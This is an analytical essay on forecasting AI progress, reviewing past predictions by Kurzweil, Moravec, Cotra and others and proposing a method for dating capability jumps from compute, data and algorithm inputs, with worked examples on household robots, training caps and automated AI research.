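The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought matching the brain would take more computing power but would happen sooner. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicted that by 2019 a $4,000 computer, in 1999 dollars, would match the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple iMac Pro that cost more than $10,000 and performed about 1.1 × 10¹³. The iMac was about 1,800 times too slow. If computing power per dollar grows 30% a year, closing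 the gap would take almost 30 years.

A computer with good graphics cards would have done better but still fallen far short of the target. The same computer would have been fast enough by Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing speed, which is lower by a factor of 200. A hardware forecast can therefore pass or fail depending only on which estimate is used as the target.

In 2005, Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. It predicted that a "singularity", a profound transformation of human capability, would follow around 2045. According to the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil chose the later date because the computing power produced each year would by then be a billion times that of all human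 brains. But on Kurzweil's figures, a single year's production would equal all human brains by the early 2030s, and AI Impacts notes that it is unclear why the transformation would require the larger amount.

Neither date has arrived, but Kurzweil's 2029 forecast looks promising. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran five-minute Turing tests with GPT-4.5. When they told it to adopt a persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet on the 2029 date requires much longer interviews, so this result doesn't settle it.

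He was wrong about where the software would come from. In 1999 he told The Christian Science Monitor (*'Human' machines*) that by 2029 scientists would be able to scan a person's brain and recreate its processes in a computer. His 2005 argument relied on brain scans doubling in resolution every year. GPT-4.5 learned from text and human feedback, so the forecast may come true without the brain scans he expected it to need.

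### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, built a more careful model in 2020 to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the training compute it would need from several biological comparisons, or anchors, most of them based on the human brain. She then projected when effective compute would reach each estimate. The median date was around 2050.

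*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, finds that the main mistake in the Bio Anchors model was the growth rate of effective compute. The model implied growth of about 3.6-fold a year, but the actual rate was about 10.7-fold. If developers in 2020 needed 12 more orders of magnitude of effective compute, reaching that level would take about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one.

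Cotra was close on both spending and the price of computing, though she left out the trend towards longer training runs. Her large error was in software progress, which she estimated at about 1.3-fold a year, compared with 3-fold in the later data. On a logarithmic scale, that error accounts for about three-quarters of the difference in growth rates. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, then assumed slower progress for harder tasks. She said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

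According to the review, a related model by Tom Davidson gives a date of 2030 for transformative AI when the newer growth rates are used. This matches current opinion among forecasters but doesn't validate the model, because transformative AI has not arrived. The threefold figure for software progress is also uncertain, since Anson Ho's range is 2 to 50.

The anchors may have worked partly by luck. Cotra considered training tasks that would take a person seconds, hours or years. Astral Codex Ten argues that all three estimates may be wrong by at least a factor of ten, but that the high and low ones cancel out, so the average is plausible.

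In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median moved to 2040. The most important reason was that she now thought automating most AI research would be enough for transformative AI, because the automated researchers could then do the rest. She also thought that training on short tasks might be sufficient, and some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters expected. She therefore revised her forecast mostly because she had changed her view of how much compute was necessary, not of when it would be available.

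Holden Karnofsky, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, defended the model in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. But the model's early bound now looks weak because, according to Astral Codex Ten, it gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI by the date that is now the median forecast.

### Exams and conversation from existing algorithms

Wissner-Gross drew a prediction from his table of lags. He suggested in Edge in 2016 that existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to write long creative works, complete standardised exams or even pass the Turing test "in a few years", if they were trained on the right datasets.

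The exams took seven years, with OpenAI reporting in March 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam. The Turing test took about nine, until Jones and Bergen's experiment in 2025. For 2016, this was an impressive forecast of what would become possible.

The essay's explanation fits the evidence less well. GPT-4 is a transformer, an architecture introduced a year after the essay. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A thousand of the 2017 chips that trained GPT-3 would have needed about 21 years for that. A company could have bought far more than a thousand, but nobody in 2016 had a good reason to.

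Much of the data already existed. Common Crawl was eight years old when Wissner-Gross wrote, and general web text turned out to matter more than special collections of exams or conversations. New data, such as the human judgments OpenAI later paid for, did help, but it wasn't the only thing missing.

### Video and robots

Writing for Freethink in 2025, Morris used his list of four breakthroughs to predict where the fifth would come from. He said it would come from a new source of data, most likely video or robots, and not from better reinforcement learning or a new kind of network.

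By December 2026, neither had produced a comparable advance. The clearest gains since then have come from agents that write software and use computers, which developers train largely with more reinforcement learning and more environments. The early reasoning models hadn't generalised well to such work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* explains that these models became much better at maths and coding but still couldn't book a flight, though by January 2026 many people thought this was changing.

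Morris expected researchers to spend 2025 and 2026 looking for everything a program could verify. That prediction was better than his main one, and it fits his view that progress depends on data.

Investors are at least putting money into robots. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes Mecka AI, a two-year-old company valued at $500 million. Mecka AI pays people to wear sensors while they make coffee or repair equipment, then sells the recordings to robot makers.

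Morris also argued that there is far more video than text. YouTube receives about 500 hours of video a minute, or about 28 trillion tokens a year at Epoch AI's conversion rate of 30 tokens per second of video. Epoch AI estimates that all online video amounts to 1,350 trillion tokens, compared with 510 trillion for text on the indexed web and 3,100 trillion for all online text, including private messages. By this measure, video would add a lot of data but would not far exceed text.

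He expected companies to use this video once models became efficient enough or computers powerful enough. That makes hardware or algorithms the limiting input, and he gave no date for either. His prediction can still come true, but nobody could have used it to predict when the next jump would happen.

### When text runs out

Forecasts of a data shortage reverse this method by predicting when an input will stop growing. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues compared the supply of text with developers' growing demand for it in *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022). They predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026, low-quality text between 2030 and 2050, and images between 2030 and 2060.

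The supply of high-quality text was growing by only 4–5% a year, while *Will We Have Enough Data?* reports that the largest datasets would have to double every 11 to 21 months. Because demand grows so much faster than supply, even a large error in supply growth hardly changes the projected date when the text runs out, but an error in the size of the stock changes it much more.

The forecast went wrong by underestimating the stock of usable text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) raised their estimate from about 10 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion and moved the date it would run out from 2024 to 2028. Other researchers had found that well-filtered web pages could be better for training than books and scientific papers, which made the usable stock about five times as large. They had also found that models could train on the same text several times, which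 multiplied the stock by another two to five.

Datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, so a thirtyfold increase in supply accounts for a delay of about 3.9 years. The increase came from better methods that made existing text more useful, not from newly written text, so the stock of data depended partly on algorithms.

The revised forecast has an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. The date also depends on how much text developers use to train each model. Many train small models on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. If they used five times the recommended amount, they would exhaust the stock of text in 2027, and at 100 times they would have exhausted it in 2025.

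Training data shows signs of scarcity in 2026. 姚 reports that good public text is dwindling and that developers are buying data from specialist companies. According to 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese report from July, AI companies are ordering up to a million used books at a time. Elon Musk has gone further, claiming that AI has exhausted all human training data. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes this, and outsiders can't check who is right.

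The expected slowdown in capabilities has not appeared. The 2022 paper warned that a shortage might slow progress, and Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, writes that the university's long-running study of AI now finds that scaling is reaching its limits. But Epoch AI's broad index was still rising at the faster, post-2024 rate in September 2026. Villalobos and colleagues had suggested that synthetic data and more efficient learning could sustain progress, and they expected scarcity to attract investment in both. Predicting a shortage is therefore a poor way to predict a slowdown, because the people best able to prevent the slowdown can also see the shortage coming.

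### Knowing what but not when

The independent writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Timing Technology* that forecasters are often right about what will become possible but rarely about when. A good idea attracts people long before it is practical, and most of them fail because something else it needs is missing. Someone eventually tries at the right moment and looks far-sighted, although many others had the same idea. Waiting for proof doesn't help, because by then the opportunity has gone. Branwen's examples include projects from MIT's Media Lab in the 1980s that other people later made successful.

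Forecasts of measurable inputs have been partly successful. Moravec accurately forecast the price of computing over two decades, and Cotra did so over five years. Spending has been harder to forecast, since Moravec missed both its long stall and its later boom. Software progress has been harder still, and it also changes how much hardware and data an ability requires. A forecaster can therefore predict quite accurately when a chip will arrive without knowing what it will make possible.

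Extending a trend in capabilities avoids the need to estimate a requirement. The research organisation METR measures how long the software tasks that models can complete take a human expert. In early 2025, the best models could handle tasks of about an hour, and that length had been doubling every seven months. The trend would have reached an eight-hour working day in November 2026. Astral Codex Ten described models as close to handling one-day tasks in February 2026, about nine months earlier.

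Other forecasts erred in both directions. The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, and its own *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* finds that progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Cotra reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on revenue. She made new forecasts about software engineering in January 2026, and within about two months she called them much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

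These errors are a matter of months, while the older forecasts could be off by decades, but the older forecasts also looked much further ahead. METR's trend implied about 57% of the actual pace between early 2025 and February 2026. Cotra's 2020 model implied about 54% of the actual growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. The two figures measure different things, but neither is evidence that extending a trend is inherently more accurate. Its errors are smaller mostly because its forecasts cover shorter periods and are corrected often.

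## Using input dates to anticipate the next jump

Moravec and Cotra each estimated one quantity well and another badly, and critics could find the errors because both showed their working. Critics can check a new forecast in the same way if the forecaster keeps its parts separate. The steps below use the fixed-proportions model as a first approximation.

1. Name the capability and a measure that already has a trend, such as the share of unfamiliar kitchens that a robot can tidy without help.
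2. List everything the capability requires, including methods, data, computing power for both training and running the system, and money.
3. Compare the supply of each input with its requirement. The input with the smallest fraction of its requirement is binding now, though a slower-growing one may arrive last.
4. Estimate a range for each requirement and for the growth of each supply.
5. Convert the ranges into dates and take the latest date, since the system needs every input.
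6. Note any input that will exceed its requirement by then, because a surplus would enlarge the jump.
7. Write down what would refute the forecast.

### From a shortfall to a date

If the supply of an input must grow R-fold and grows g-fold each year, it will be sufficient after t = ln R / ln g years. Suppose a method needs 30 times today's training compute. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. At fourfold growth, the method becomes usable in about 2.5 years, around the middle of 2029. At 2.5-fold growth, it becomes usable in 3.7 years, around August 2030.

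The requirement is usually harder to estimate than the growth rate.

| Compute required, relative to today | Years at fourfold growth | Years at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 10× | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 30× | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 100× | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 300× | 4.1 | 6.2 |

A forecaster who is confident only that the next jump will need 10 to 100 times today's compute, and who considers both growth rates plausible, has to give a range of 1.7 to 5.0 years. Each further factor of ten in the compute needed adds 1.7 years at the faster rate and 2.5 at the slower one. Cotra's estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI spanned many factors of ten, so better data on chips could do little to narrow her range of dates.

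Software progress brings the dates forward by reducing the compute needed. If it cuts that requirement threefold a year, the 30-fold shortfall closes in 1.4 years if compute grows fourfold a year, and in 1.7 years if it grows 2.5-fold. But researchers measured that rate of software progress on established methods, and a new method may improve much faster or slower.

When a jump needs several inputs, the date by which all of them are ready is later than their separate dates suggest. If three inputs each have an even chance of being ready by 2029 and the chances are independent, the chance that all three will be ready by then is one in eight. In practice the chances are linked, because developers work hardest on whatever is holding them back, so one in eight is probably too low.

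### Which growth rate to use

The 2.5-fold rate is Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate of growth in the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. Growth had been about sixfold in 2023, when developers rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100. Projecting the 2023 rate forward would have given a 30-fold increase in less than two years. Weak signs point to a further slowdown since 2024, but they may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

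Other measures of computing power are growing faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity. Epoch AI also found that the size of the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, and estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

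| Measure | Growth per year | Years to grow 30-fold |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 3.7 |
| Raw capacity of AI chips | 2.6× | 3.6 |
| Largest data centre | 3.3× | 2.9 |
| Training compute, notable models | 4.1× | 2.4 |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6× | 2.2 |
| Training compute, leading language models | 5× | 2.1 |

The right measure depends on the capability. A capability that comes from thousands of agents working together depends on the capacity to run them, whereas one that comes from a larger model depends on training compute.

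Training compute can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. If it grows fourfold a year while supply grows 2.5-fold, a single training run's share of the world's computing power rises 1.6-fold a year, unless developers train for longer. That share would have to triple for the 30-fold increase to arrive in 2.5 years. This is possible for now because much of the world's AI computing power is outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the industry's.

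### From surplus to shortage

In Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), Steve Newman attributes the recent pace of AI partly to an overhang. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mainly for video games, and chip factories could easily switch to new designs. Huge amounts of text were already digital. Newman says the supply of AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. That may be too high, because his seven-month doubling time implies about 170-fold growth.

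By May 2026, when Newman was writing, the surplus had become a shortage. Rents for four-year-old H100 chips, which had been falling, had begun to soar. One analyst he cites expected AI to use most of the world's memory-chip production in 2026 and 69% in 2027. Factories therefore have less capacity left to divert from other products, and growth rates from the surplus years may overstate future growth.

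Whether computing power is already the limiting input depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how much text Nvidia's latest chips could generate if all of them ran one large open model. They could produce about 20 billion tokens a second with requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with requests of 128,000 tokens, which are more typical of long programming sessions. Epoch's rough estimates of demand ranged from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. Supply was growing 3.4-fold a year and token use about tenfold. If both rates continued, a fivefold surplus would disappear in about 18 months. But token counts combine large and small models, so demand for large models may be growing more slowly.

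A slow-growing input limits the supply of computing only after any surplus of that input is gone. An online calculator for a Stanford course leaves this out and sets the growth of computing supply equal to that of its slowest-growing input. By default this is energy, at 15% a year, while chip production grows 45%. If there were twice as much electricity as today's chips could use, and both grew at these rates, chips would take three years to use up the surplus.

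### An example: household robots

For a robot that tidies unfamiliar kitchens, the necessary inputs include methods, computing power, recordings of physical work, and the robots themselves.

At least some of the methods already exist. The transformer has led to much better robotics models, according to Epoch AI. Nobody knows whether it is enough for reliable housework, but developers could learn more by training the same model on 1%, 10% and 100% of their recordings and checking whether its success rate keeps rising.

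Recordings are scarcer than text because they can't be collected from anything like the web, so companies such as Mecka AI have to pay people to make them. At Epoch AI's rate of 30 tokens per second of video, one person recording for 2,000 hours a year produces 216 million tokens. About 1,400 people would need one year to match the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3, and about 83,000 would need one year to match the 18 trillion behind Qwen2.5. At an assumed $20 an hour, the smaller collection would cost about $56 million and the larger about $3.3 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic already spend billions on data, so a sufficiently confident company could pay for either.

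These totals are only a guide to scale. A robot may learn much less from a second of video than a language model learns from 30 tokens of text, and human hands don't move like a robot's. Realistic simulations might replace some of the recordings, as self-play replaced human game records in Go.

Training compute looks plentiful by comparison. Under the Chinchilla rule, 300 billion tokens suit a 15-billion-parameter model, which would take 2.7 × 10²² FLOP to train. The larger collection suits a 900-billion-parameter model, which would take about 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a tenth of the total reported for GPT-6 Astra.

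Running the model on a robot could be harder. A language model generally has to read its parameters from memory for each token it generates. At one byte per parameter and 30 tokens a second, the smaller model would have to read 450 gigabytes a second, about 6% of the memory bandwidth of one data-centre chip in Epoch AI's analysis. The larger model would need more than three of these chips. A robot could connect to a data centre instead if the delay was acceptable.

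Robot bodies are another possible constraint. Newman notes in Second Thoughts that China has a large lead in making motors, batteries and other robot components, and that much of its AI work goes into robots, factories and driving. Chinese companies might therefore be the first to have all the inputs, even though they have fewer advanced chips.

On this evidence, recordings are the limiting input, but there is no public figure for how many hours companies have collected or how fast the total is growing. Suppose the largest collection has to grow 10-fold to 300-fold, and it grows threefold to tenfold a year. It would then be large enough in one to 5.2 years, between late 2027 and early 2032. The growth figures are assumptions, so this range illustrates the method and isn't a serious forecast. A later date would mean a larger surplus of chips, since five years of 2.5-fold annual growth is a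 98-fold increase. With that surplus, the success rate could rise very quickly once the recordings existed.

The diagnosis that a shortage of recordings limits robots would be wrong if success rates jumped while collections were still small. It would also be wrong if developers collected 300 times as many recordings and robots improved no faster than before, which would mean something else was missing.

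### Where warnings fail

This procedure can't give a date for a method that nobody has invented or published. Even a published method may be a poor guide if outsiders can test it only at small scale, where an improvement that depends on scale can be too small to notice.

Outsiders can study new abilities in open models, whose parameters anyone can download, but open models gain these abilities later than closed ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open model at security tasks matched the best closed models from six or seven months earlier.

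Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's broad capabilities index. Extending the trend for reasoning models to early November gives about 168, so the model was roughly five months ahead of the trend. Forecasters could not have predicted this lead from public figures on chip sales. Anthropic may have used a larger share of its chips, a new method or better data, and outsiders can't tell which.

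Spending can serve as a proxy for some inputs that companies don't disclose. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But during a shortage, part of any increase may go to higher prices. If spending doubles while rental prices rise by 50%, a company gets only a third more computing power.

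False alarms are the other problem. Suppose that 3% of tasks see a jump in a given year, and that a warning precedes 80% of jumps but also appears in 20% of years without a jump. The chance of a jump after a warning is then (0.03 × 0.8)/(0.03 × 0.8 + 0.97 × 0.2), or 11%. This is almost four times the 3% a planner would otherwise assume, but nearly nine in ten warnings would be false. Such a warning could justify extra safety tests, but probably not an expensive shutdown. Without a warning, the chance of a jump that year would be less than 1%.

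### Would a pause store up a jump?

If governments limited training while chips kept improving, developers might make several years of progress at once when the limit ended. There are few clear examples of this among past technologies. But a limit on compute might also slow the search for new methods, which would make the jump smaller.

Forethought's work suggests that capping the size of training runs would also slow progress in algorithms. One proposed international agreement would set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP. Its drafters assumed that software progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year. At that rate, a run at the cap in five years would match a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP using today's methods, so the drafters also wanted to restrict research on algorithms. But much of the measured progress came from methods whose gains grew with compute. Forethought estimates that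 at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. Over five years, the slower rate gives a 25-fold gain and the faster rate a 380-fold gain.

The slower rate may be too high for a cap imposed now, since nearly all the gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer. Or it may be too low, because it covers only how well models predict text. Forethought expects reinforcement learning to depend on scale too, but says there is no conclusive evidence.

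Slower research under a cap doesn't rule out a jump afterwards. If a cap lasted three years and chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, sales would be about 16 times as large by the end. If the cap reduced demand enough to halve growth on a logarithmic scale, they would be four times as large. The shortage of 2026 makes the higher figure more plausible than it would have been a few years ago, because customers want chips for running existing models. Those chips would be in use during the cap, but developers could outbid other users for them as soon as it ended.

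Methods that work only at large scale could add to the jump. Forethought gives the example of a method that would triple efficiency if found today but might improve it a hundredfold if found later, with more compute available. A cap could delay several such discoveries until researchers could run large experiments again. The two sides of the dispute are therefore partly describing different periods, since a cap can slow progress while it lasts and speed it up when it ends. Lifting the cap gradually would make the jump less sudden. If the cap rose fourfold a year, a 16-fold increase in training compute would take two years.

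The opposite policy would let compute grow while slowing research on methods. Under one such plan, *AI 2040*, training runs would grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² FLOP by 2035. Forethought doubts this would work, because larger runs make good methods easier to find. If Forethought is right, governments that want to delay new methods would do better to limit compute than to limit research alone.

### Would automated research bring methods sooner?

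AI systems now do some of the work of AI research, which could shorten the wait for a missing method. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as capabilities progressing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. This is her own interpretation of an investigation by METR, and she had not seen the unredacted report.

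Faster research may not be enough to produce a missing method. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a shortage of human researchers could still hold back new algorithms if AI agents can do only part of the work, perhaps because they lack the judgment to choose promising ideas.

They also work out when AI's help would make progress accelerate without growth in compute or staff. Let a be the percentage change in the pace of algorithmic improvement when existing algorithms become 1% more efficient, b the percentage change in that pace when AI becomes 1% more capable, and c the percentage change in AI capability when algorithms become 1% more efficient. Progress accelerates if a + bc is greater than 1. If a is 0.2, b is 1.5 and c is 0.4, the total is 0.8 and progress gradually slows. If b is 2.5 instead, the total is 1.2 and progress accelerates, but a shortage of compute for experiments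 could lower b again.

Their rough calibration suggests that the real total is still below 1. They find that each extra point on Epoch's capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the total to reach 1, and they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. They also say that the effect has been growing and that the data are too poor to rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

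Scale-dependent methods could make past progress a misleading guide, because research by AI might speed up while compute stayed nearly constant. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks this error is small, because companies probably compare their methods every few months and compute doesn't grow much in that time. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and last year's methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, a 3.3-fold gain. Comparing the methods at last year's scale of 10²⁵ FLOP reduces the gain to 2.5-fold, which is still about three-quarters of the measured progress on a logarithmic scale. His conclusion depends on a guess about how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the figures.

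The supply of experiments may be a tighter limit. In the latest year of Epoch AI's data, the capacity to run agents grew about 1.8 times as much as raw computing capacity. If that continues, there will be a growing number of automated researchers for each large experiment. Whitfill and Wu's estimates conflict on whether the added researchers can make up for the shortage of experiments. Methods that work in small tests are therefore the most likely to arrive sooner, while those that need full-sized runs may still be delayed until more chips are available.

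For a known method that lacks only compute, even a large acceleration in research would change the date only modestly. With chips growing 2.5-fold a year, raising software progress from threefold to ninefold a year would close the 30-fold shortfall in 1.1 years instead of 1.7. The effect could be much larger for a method nobody has found yet, but we can't calculate it without a starting date.
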